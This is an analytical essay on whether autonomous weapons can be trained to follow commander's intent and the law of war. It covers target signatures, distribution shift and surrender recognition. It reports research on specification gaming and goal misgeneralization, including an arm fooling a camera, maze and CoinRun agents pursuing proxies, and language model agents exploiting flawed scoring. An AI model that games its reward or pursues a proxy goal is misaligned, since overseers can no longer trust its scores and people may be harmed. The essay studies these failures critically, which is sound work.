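# Can a weapon be trained on what commanders mean? Surrender, protected status and proportionality

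## Orders, the law of war and what a weapon is trained to recognise

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some, such as landmines, are very simple. Others recognise targets with software that has learned from many example images or radar returns how a tank or a missile launcher appears to a sensor. An officer who sends such a weapon into battle wants a military result without attacks on people whom the law of war protects, which requires more than matching a learned pattern. Engineers cannot directly measure everything the officer wants, so they train the software on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy.

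### What an order leaves unsaid

Suppose a brigade commander gives the order "destroy the armour crossing the bridge". Armour means tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles. The order names a kind of object, a place and an action. Any competent subordinate would take the commander to want a good deal else:

- The attack should hit enemy tanks, and leave alone the enemy models that friendly troops captured last week and now drive themselves.
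- The bridge should stay up if the brigade needs it tomorrow.
- A bus or an ambulance stuck between the tanks should come through unharmed.
- Crew members who climb out wounded, or with their hands raised, should live.
- If refugees fill the bridge, the attack should wait, unless stopping the column matters enough to justify their deaths.
- If a ceasefire begins before the column arrives, the order lapses.

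In armies, "commander's intent" is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. Subordinates rely on it when the plan no longer fits events. For a machine, it is more useful to define the term broadly as what the commander wants to achieve and avoid, including what is not stated in the order.

Some of what an order leaves unsaid is written down in the rules of engagement. These are instructions from higher authority on when, where and against whom troops may use force, and with which weapons. They cannot permit what the law forbids, and they are often stricter than the law. For instance, a headquarters may require a second sighting before any strike, or a general's approval for strikes near a town.

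The order can be short because the lieutenant who receives it has trained on the same exercises as her commander and has been taught the law of war. She also knows things too obvious for a manual to state, such as that a school bus is not armour and that a man bleeding in the road has stopped fighting. If she is unsure, she can ask. The order only has to specify the vehicles and the bridge, which she could not work out alone. Soldiers do misread orders, and some knowingly break the law, but the commander can at least count on this shared knowledge. A weapon has only as much of it as its developers managed to build in.

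### The rules the order takes for granted

Much of what the lieutenant knows about whom to spare is law. The fullest statement of that law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, explains what these rules require of anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. It pairs most of the treaty articles it cites with a rule of customary law, which can also bind states outside the treaty.

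The principle of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their immunity from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

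Article 52(2) defines a military objective by two tests. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank passes the first test by its nature. A civilian lorry that the army has requisitioned passes it by use, but only while that use lasts. The bridge can pass it by location, since one of the ICRC's examples is a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The law may well allow the brigade to destroy the bridge. Only the commander's intent requires keeping it standing, so a weapon that obeyed every legal rule could still ruin the plan by destroying it.

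Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender or incapacity. Article 40 forbids fighting under a policy of leaving no survivors.

The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), covers civilians who are not the target of an attack. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must judge this beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee, and the article sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

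Article 57 deals with precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must also call off or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. After launch, they can meet this last duty only if a person or a system is still monitoring the attack.

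Finally, Article 50(1) presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and Article 52(3) makes the same presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt.

The ICRC argues that the legal categories "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It has a stake in this claim because it is campaigning for new treaty limits on these weapons, but one of its examples is hard to refute. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell for his own profit remains protected from attack. If he intends to give them to the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and soldiers may lawfully attack him while he does it, even though a camera over the gate would record the same thing in both cases.

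### Labels and target signatures

A recognition system learns from labelled examples. Developers gather recordings from the sensors that the weapon will carry, and people go through them marking what each one contains: tank, lorry, bus, nothing. The answer attached to each recording is its label. The system is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, usually a neural network. It takes in a recording and gives out a probability for each possible label. In the standard method, training consists of finding the values, written together as θ, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

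L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

N is the number of examples, x_i is a recording, y_i is its label, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the network gives to that label. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is only 0.1. A program adjusts all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats this over many batches of examples. The developers then test the network on recordings they held back from training.

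The recordings and the labels are this formula's only connection to the world, so the commander's intent can enter the training only if one or the other reflects it. Someone who labels a picture "tank" identifies the kind of object it shows. The labeller is not asked whether destroying that tank would offer a definite military advantage on the day of some future attack, and could not tell from the picture. The label is therefore a proxy for "something the commander wants hit and may lawfully hit". On an open plain where every tank belongs to the enemy, the two nearly coincide.

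Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a probability into a choice. Suppose the software at the bridge gives a "tank" score of 0.97 to a tank in plain view, 0.70 to a tank under cut branches and 0.62 to a bulldozer under a tarpaulin. With a threshold of 0.6, the weapon may attack all three. With a threshold of 0.9, it may attack neither the bulldozer nor the camouflaged tank. The Protocol leaves doubt to the judgement of people on the spot, but the developer or user of such a weapon fixes an acceptable level of doubt in advance. The score measures only doubt about the label, so the tank in plain view would still score 0.97 if its crew had raised a white flag, unless the developers had built the software to look for flags.

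A target signature is the sensor pattern by which a system recognises a target. The ICRC uses the term generalised "target profile", and its examples are the shape, the infrared or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The profile describes a type of target rather than a specific one. Engineers can write a profile by hand, as with a mine that explodes under a certain weight, or let software learn one from labelled examples. Sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, light, movement, weight and sound. Legal status is not a physical quantity, so a profile can capture it only where it happens to coincide with appearance.

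What a weapon recognises and what it may lawfully attack match fairly well for some targets. A weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely, on the ICRC's account, to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon designed to attack utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a civilian bus carried troops for a time but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Its shape and engine heat would be the same throughout, so even a perfect bus detector could not show whether it was still a military target.

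People are even harder to identify as lawful targets. In a 2019 policy note for the British organisation Article 36, Maya Brehm describes how a weapon might detect human beings through "proxy indicators" such as contours, features or gestures. She argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. That seems legally right, because civilians carry guns in many places and a wounded soldier may still have a rifle.

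Modern software can go beyond simple signatures, because a trained network can use an object's surroundings as well as its outline. A truck in the middle of a tank column is more likely to be carrying soldiers than the same truck outside a market, and more sensors and longer observation would improve the guess further. But each added cue is another correlation that held in the training examples, and a system can rely on it so heavily that it learns a wrong goal that matched the right one only in those examples.

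### From recognition to attack

A recognition system becomes part of a weapon when its output triggers force. In the process described in Brehm's note for Article 36, sensors collect data, algorithms classify the data against target profiles fixed beforehand, and actuators apply force, with no person evaluating the data in between. At the bridge, an officer might activate a drone with a search area, a time limit and the class "armoured vehicle". The drone scans the area and scores what it finds. It then picks one of the objects above the threshold by some rule, perhaps the highest score or the leading vehicle, and strikes it.

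The officer with the drone therefore has to consider the bus before it reaches the bridge, whereas the lieutenant could deal with it when she saw it. At activation, nobody knows which vehicle will set off the strike, or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its activity, allowing for foreseeable changes in the situation. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that views on this differ.

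The weapon also cannot be left to learn the missing knowledge while in use. In the ICRC's view, a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature if its learning changed how it applied force after an attack had begun, in ways its user could not foresee. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to review new weapons for legality. It argues that no reviewer could vouch for a system that rewrites itself in the field. If these views are right, any knowledge the weapon is to have of the commander's intent must be in place before launch.

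If the same recognition software only shows a score and an officer decides whether to fire, it is a decision-support system, which the ICRC does not define as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen.

Under most official definitions, a weapon can count as autonomous without understanding intent. The US Defense Department's definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote as typical, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator could override it. Britain's definition used to be much narrower. A 2017 doctrine paper reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop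 any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that Britain chose this definition so that it could make that denial, and the defence ministry has since softened it.

States negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty, have disagreed over the verb "identify", among other wording. The draft under discussion in September 2025 covered systems that can "select and engage" a target, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, lists "identify" among that week's most debated issues. By December the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, read "identify, select, and engage". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report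 by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Shortly before the adoption he put two understandings on record, which survive in an unofficial United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The second was that the definition covers a system that selects its own targets within a category or class, but not one sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. The bridge order could fit either case. If the staff have been tracking one column since dawn and send a weapon against those vehicles, people have selected the targets. If the weapon's instructions amount to "armour, near this bridge, before nightfall", the weapon selects them, and the result depends on how closely "armour" matches what the commander meant.

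Lundgren and Wood note that weapons that choose in this sense have existed for decades, including anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines. The ICRC adds the rapid-fire guns that protect ships, active protection systems and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Armed forces have typically used these weapons, apart from mines, against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can step in.

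That restraint may be loosening. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported activists' claims that drones able to strike on their own are already in use in some conflicts. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Outsiders can seldom verify such claims, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the final strike. A tank column on a bridge is among the easier targets for such a weapon, but even there the word "armour" covers only a small part of what the commander wants. Which parts of the order can be measured, at least by proxy?

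## How a weapon can pass every test and still pursue the wrong goal

A vehicle's shape and a confirmed hit are easy to measure, but who is driving the vehicle, and for whom, is not. A weapon trained on what is easy to measure may do well in every trial its developers run, then attack the wrong people in a different war without anything having broken. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The intended goal depends on facts that the target signature does not contain.
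2. Training rewards the system for responding to the signature.
3. On the test range, the signature and the intended goal agree, or very nearly.
4. In some theatres, meaning the regions and circumstances in which wars are fought, the two part.
5. The system then acts competently on the signature.

Such a weapon can therefore pass every test and still pursue the wrong goal. How often this will happen is a separate question, and each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

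Premise 1 needs only one pair of cases that look the same to the sensor but differ in law, such as the ICRC's bus before and after its return to civilian use. Checking premise 2 means reading the labelling instructions and scoring rules to see whether they cover legal status at all. Manufacturers rarely publish these, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

Premise 3 requires counting the test cases in which following the signature would give the wrong answer. If there are none, the developers' objective is underspecified, meaning that several different goals fit the training data equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same set of behaviours is optimal for both under all the training conditions. A perfect score in such an environment cannot show which of the two goals the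 system has learned.

The evidence for premise 4 is about people and their vehicles, such as how many old army lorries farmers have bought and what refugees drive when they flee. An army could find out much of this before it sends the weapon. Testing premise 5 requires an experiment in which the signature and the goal point to different targets, to see whether the system performs badly or skilfully pursues the wrong target. Most of the laboratory work bears on premise 5.

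### The same recogniser in two theatres

Suppose a weapon recognises military-looking vehicles perfectly and attacks every one it finds. On the range, developers test it against 500 of them. Soldiers drive 495, and civilians who have no part in the fighting drive the other 5, which are army-surplus lorries. The weapon attacks all 500, so 1% of its attacks are wrong. In a new theatre it meets another 500 military-looking vehicles, but the army there sold off its old fleet years ago and civilians drive 150 of them. The weapon again attacks all 500, so 30% of its attacks are wrong.

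The recogniser has not changed in any way. Let K be the number of vehicles with the signature that civilians drive, and M the number that soldiers drive. The probability that a vehicle is protected, given that it has the signature, is

P(protected | signature) = K / (K + M)

This comes to 5/500 = 0.01 on the range and 150/500 = 0.30 in the new theatre. K and M both describe the place, not the software.

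An imperfect recogniser gives the same result. If it detects a share d of the lorries, regardless of who is driving, the weapon attacks dK civilian lorries and dM military ones. The proportion of attacks that are wrong is dK / (dK + dM), which equals K / (K + M) because d cancels out. Raising the score threshold lowers d, so the weapon attacks fewer lorries, but the same proportion of those attacks is wrong. The proportion can improve only if the recording contains some sign of who is driving, such as mattresses tied to the roof, and the system has learned to respond to it.

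More testing on the same range would not help either. With 5 wrong attacks in 500, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Testing 50,000 vehicles would narrow that interval around the range's own error rate without moving it closer to 30%. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift, and here the only difference is who owns the lorries.

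### Misclassification, gaming and misgeneralization

Three faults can lead a weapon to attack something it should have spared, and each needs a different repair.

Misclassification, the familiar kind of failure, happens when the software gives an object the wrong label. For example, it might give a combine harvester under a camouflage net a high score for "rocket launcher". Better cameras and more training pictures of harvesters should reduce such mistakes. The weapon in the lorry example doesn't misclassify anything, because all 500 vehicles do look military.

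Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using feedback from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In combat training, developers might give a simulated drone one point for every confirmed hit, and count a hit as confirmed when there is a burst of heat at a vehicle's position. The drone could then collect points by repeatedly striking burnt-out wrecks, which are easier to hit because they cannot move away. More training may not fix this. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models exploited flawed scoring in simple grid games, and further training by reward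 did not correct them.

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a wrong goal that matched the right one in training, then pursues it competently in new conditions. Suppose the developers fix the scoring, and reviewers who know exactly who was in each vehicle mark every simulated attack correctly. If enemy soldiers drove every army lorry in the simulation, a drone that learned to attack army lorries would earn the same marks as one that learned to attack lorries driven by enemy soldiers. In the new theatre, the first drone follows an army lorry with a family in it, anticipates its turn at a junction and hits it.

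The score is one way to tell these last two apart. A system that games its objective still scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The simulator would award full points for the wrecks, but the reviewers would mark the family's lorry as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving a system an imperfect proxy as its goal from a system learning the wrong general lesson from its training data.

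The five civilian lorries on the range could fall on either side of that line, depending on how they were labelled. If the labellers marked all 500 vehicles "military vehicle, attack", the feedback was wrong in five cases and the developers misspecified the objective. If they marked the five as protected, the feedback was right but there was too little of it to matter. The attacks in the new theatre would look the same in both cases, but fixing the first problem would take better labels, and fixing the second would take many more lorries like those five.

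### The coin and the maze

Langosco and colleagues gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries actions and training strengthens those that led to reward. Their main test was CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin always lay against a wall at the far right. The agent practised on 100,000 different computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a route.

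The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. It had learned to play the game well, but "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training as "get the coin".

An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often that would happen if the coin were invisible. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. When it missed the coin, it carried on to the right and jumped up and down at the end of the level. A weapon's hit rate can mislead in the same way. In the new theatre of the lorry example, 70% of the weapon's attacks are on soldiers, but only because soldiers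 happen to drive 70% of the vehicles there.

Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates how much reward is still to come, called the critic. The coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest near the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the spot the critic rated most highly. So the two parts had learned different proxies, and neither was the coin. A developer who finds one proxy in a weapon should not assume it is the only one.

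Further experiments used mazes:

- Agents trained with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.
- In a third task only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

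Destroying vehicles is a military counterpart to the keys. It is usually a means to something else, such as stopping an advance, and a drone that learned to pursue the means as a goal could keep destroying vehicles after the column had turned back.

In CoinRun, agents went after the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

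### What counts as a wrong goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behavior fits some other goal and not the intended one. A system is capable, roughly, if a little extra training or a different prompt would get it to do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

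In one of their examples, only the episode length changed between training and testing. An agent in a grid world collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, with monsters almost always around. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included quiet periods, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

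Here the agent's own success changed the conditions, and a weapon's success could too. If a weapon destroys some of the enemy's armour on the first day and the enemy pulls back the rest, a larger share of the military-looking vehicles still on the road will belong to civilians.

Another case involved an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went wrong, the agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its falling score. In an example without reinforcement learning, they showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sums that each contained two unknown numbers. The model learned to prompt for the missing values,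 and it still output "What's 6?" when given a sum with nothing missing.

They also repeated the coin experiment. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. But Shah and colleagues warn that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### Experiments since 2025

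In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many training levels must separate the true goal from a proxy. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy there and do badly on the true goal, as in a maze where the cheese is not in its usual corner. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of their three tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. Together with the 2% that worked in CoinRun, these results suggest that no single percentage is safe for every task.

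They also proved a theorem that applies to the lorries. Real training never finds a perfect system, so developers accept any system that scores within a small margin ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, the accepted systems can include one that pursues only the proxy, and its guaranteed loss in use grows in proportion to β. For the lorries, α is 0.01 and β is 0.30. Suppose the reviewers' marks are right and the army accepts any weapon that is correct in 98% of cases. A weapon that attacks everything with the signature is correct in 99% and passes. Premise 3 therefore requires only that disagreements on the range be rarer than the errors the army will tolerate.

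The same researchers tried a method that searches for the training levels where the agent falls furthest short and repeats them. Agents trained this way often learned the right goal where ordinary training had failed, which supports the view that rarity caused the failure. The method assumes that the reward is correct in those rare cases, so for a lorry, somebody has to know who was driving.

Premise 5 would fail if a system behaved erratically in unfamiliar conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents had consistent preferences in situations their training had not covered. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. By giving each object a single score per agent, they correctly predicted which of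 two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back.

Shape usually mattered more to these agents than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Both teams used similar networks in mazes, so a developer can hardly predict from general principles which feature a weapon will learn. Brown and Young found that an agent's preferences depend in a regular way on its whole training history, and they could model that dependence. They also found that goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If an army retrained a weapon for a new theatre, some of the old goal might survive.

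Mazes are a long way from machines that act in the physical world. Vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm, are somewhat closer. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in simulation by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five reached almost exclusively for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, found the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

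The researchers also looked inside π0.5. Its internal processing picked out the object in its new position, yet the arm mostly went to the old one. They traced this to two routes by which the instruction reaches the arm, one through the image and a direct one that bypasses it. By a stricter count, the unmodified model succeeded 29 times in 200. When they blocked the route through the image, it never succeeded. When they blocked the direct route instead, it succeeded 64 times. In the original scenes, with the direct route still blocked, the arm found the object 199 times out of 200, so the direct route had hardly any effect there and a test in familiar scenes would not have exposed it. Large models that can state the rules of war correctly may have the same problem, because a system can contain the right information and still act on something else.

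*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also tested robot models, using new combinations of familiar objects, places and instructions. GR00T-N1.6 took the correct one of two objects every time when the instruction used "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time when it used "red" or "blue". Guessing would have given 50%. In training, the word "red" had coincided with a downward movement, and the model had apparently learned the movement rather than the colour. The researchers saw similar failures on real robots. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. Another 50,000 recordings of army lorries driven by soldiers would not add it.

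None of these systems is a weapon, and the experimenters chose conditions in which the proxy and the goal would require different behavior. The results make premise 5 credible for several kinds of learning system, but estimating any particular drone's failure rate would require trials with that drone.

### Does a recogniser have a goal?

An engineer might object that a recogniser only outputs scores and has no goals. On this view, the 30% of wrong attacks is the ordinary error that statisticians expect when someone applies a model to a new population, and talk of wrong goals only makes a known problem sound mysterious.

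Langosco and colleagues partly support this. They write that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, which is how most recognisers are trained, using labelled examples. Shah and colleagues do apply the idea to recognisers. They describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, because every wolf in its training set stood in snow, and they call this a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. Their definition allows that, but it also makes almost any learned shortcut a goal.

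The reply in *Off Target* is that making a system more capable improves the results if the system is merely not good enough, but may make them worse if it has learned the wrong objective. Its example is a targeting system that gets better at finding the wrong targets. CNAS contrasts this with older failures of reliability, for which better engineering is the natural answer. In 1991 a software timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three.

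CNAS offers an argument and no new experiment, but the lorry example supports it. Suppose an earlier version of the recogniser detected 80% of military-looking vehicles. In the new theatre, the weapon would make 400 attacks, 120 of them on civilians. With the perfect version, it would make 500 attacks, 150 of them on civilians. The better recogniser would do more harm, even though the share of attacks on civilians would stay at 30%. A sensor that could see into the cab, together with labels that recorded who was there, would reduce the harm. Whether greater capability helps depends on whether it adds the facts that the signature lacks.

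For a recogniser whose output triggers a hand-written firing rule, the engineer is right about the fault. P(protected | signature) describes it completely, without the word "goal". The practical advice is to estimate K and M for the theatre and not deploy the weapon there if the result is too high. CNAS also warns that misaligned systems may compound their errors and resist correction, but a fixed recogniser can do neither.

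The engineer's view fails for a system that has learned to search, choose and manoeuvre, because its choices affect which vehicles it meets. Suppose a drone trained to make as many hits per hour as possible has learned to favour vehicles in the open. In the new theatre the soldiers hide their lorries and the civilians do not, so 80 of the 350 military lorries and 120 of the 150 civilian lorries are in the open. Of the 200 vehicles the drone favours, 60% are therefore protected, compared with 30% of all the lorries. To predict that figure, an analyst has to know the goal the drone has learned as well as what it can recognise. CNAS is right about this kind of system, because a more skilful drone would reach those 200 vehicles sooner.

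## Surrendering and wounded combatants

In the lorry example, the drivers' status as civilians or soldiers did not change while the weapon observed them. But a soldier's legal status can change in the second or two it takes him to raise his hands, while his uniform, body heat and often his rifle stay the same. So a weapon that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier must still identify which soldiers have stopped fighting.

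### The conditions of Article 41

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat, or should recognise as such in the circumstances. The ICRC gives three conditions, and any one of them is enough:

1. The person is in the enemy's power.
2. He makes it clear that he means to surrender.
3. Wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left him unable to defend himself.

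In all three cases, the combatant keeps the protection only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) sets out in full the customary version of the rule, which adds shipwreck to the third case.

The lawyer Michael Cottier writes, in a commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, that the rule is meant to cover the time between a soldier dropping out of the fight and gaining the more secure status of a prisoner of war. That may take a few minutes when infantry are fighting at close range, or all day if a drone finds the soldier and the nearest enemy soldier is ten kilometres away.

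The words "should be recognized" mean that an attacker can break the rule by failing to notice that someone is hors de combat, but criminal liability is narrower. Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that attacking such a person is a war crime under the Protocol only if the attacker knows that he is hors de combat. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon and never sees whom it hits will rarely know that, so the threat of prosecution gives armies little reason to improve the weapon's ability to recognize people who are hors de combat.

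The second and third conditions require a weapon's sensors to detect quite different things. A surrendering soldier is trying to communicate, and it is up to him to make his intention clear, so the weapon has to interpret a gesture. A soldier with a head wound may be unable to signal at all. Cottier, again in a passage from the Case Matrix Network, writes that the law requires no particular signal when it is obvious to the attackers that their targets are hors de combat. The weapon therefore has to assess the wounded soldier's medical condition from the air.

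### What a surrendering soldier does

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) wrote what he believed was the first detailed treatment of whether autonomous weapons could recognise surrender. He assumes for the sake of argument that they can tell a tank from a car. He also suggests that they could find enemy infantry by counting every body-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy soldier. But a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that signature, as would an unconscious man lying on his rifle.

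Part of the difficulty is that the weapon has to detect that people have put down their weapons, left cover and raised their hands, perhaps through smoke or in poor light, while it is moving. In 2015 Sparrow judged that even the best computer vision systems could not reliably recognise objects under such conditions, and he expected surrender to remain hard for robots to recognise for perhaps several decades. This is now the most dated part of his case, because computer vision has improved a great deal and software that locates a person's limbs in ordinary video is now common.

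His other argument doesn't depend on the quality of the camera. The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share the same conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is at bottom a matter of recognising intentions, and he identifies three of them:

1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control.
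2. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy perceives the first intention.
3. He intends to make it negligent or unreasonable for the enemy not to perceive it.

A soldier behind a wall who has decided to surrender has only the first intention. If he pushes his rifle through a gap and hopes somebody notices, he also has the second. If he walks into the open with his arms up, facing the enemy, he has all three.

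Sparrow includes the third because surrender is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative act, like making a promise. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes the promise. Likewise, a soldier who gives the signal and sincerely means to stop fighting has surrendered, and the enemy may no longer attack him.

This makes "surrendered" an awkward label. A tank is a tank whether or not anyone is looking at it, but whether a soldier has surrendered depends partly on what his enemy could reasonably be expected to notice. Buchan builds that into the second question of his three-part test, which he derived from the practice of states in land warfare:

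- Has the person done something positive that clearly shows he no longer intends to take part in hostilities?
- Is it reasonable, in the circumstances at the time, for the opposing force to discern the offer?
- Has he submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

For a human enemy, the second question depends on what an ordinary attentive soldier would notice. The standard for a drone is less clear. It could be whatever that particular drone can perceive, but then an army could reduce its duties by fitting a cheap thermal camera on which a white cloth hardly shows. Another possible standard is what an attentive soldier in the same place would notice, which would require the drone to match both his eyesight and his knowledge of how people in that war surrender. This second reading seems closer to the Protocol's "should be recognized", though the article does not say so explicitly.

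Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning a protected status, and feigned surrender is the standard example. Sparrow argues that a weapon would have to distinguish real surrenders from feigned ones, which is much harder than recognising the signal. If the weapon spares everyone who raises their hands, soldiers can raise their hands when it appears and go back to fighting once it has left. The weapon might detect that a unit opened fire again after "surrendering". But before attacking that unit the next time it signalled surrender, the weapon would need to establish with high confidence that both surrenders were deliberate tricks.

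Sincere surrenders can look like tricks too. An autonomous weapon probably cannot take prisoners, and if soldiers surrender to one and nobody comes to collect them, Sparrow thinks they could rightfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time. From the air, that would be hard to distinguish from perfidy. He worries that armies would come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. Soldiers also do not commit perfidy if they stop firing when a superior weapon arrives, in the hope that it will leave them alone.

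### Hands, white cloth, dropped rifles and halted tanks

A developer who cannot measure intentions will have to use visible signs as proxies, which can fail in two ways. In a miss, the weapon classifies a surrendering soldier as a fighter and attacks a protected person. In a false alarm, it classifies a fighter as surrendering and lets him go, or leads friendly troops to approach him unprepared.

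There is no official list of signs of surrender. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a study for the Geneva security institute DCAF, found that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising hands. They think these signs have enough support among states to count as a legally recognisable surrender, but they found much less agreement about any other signs.

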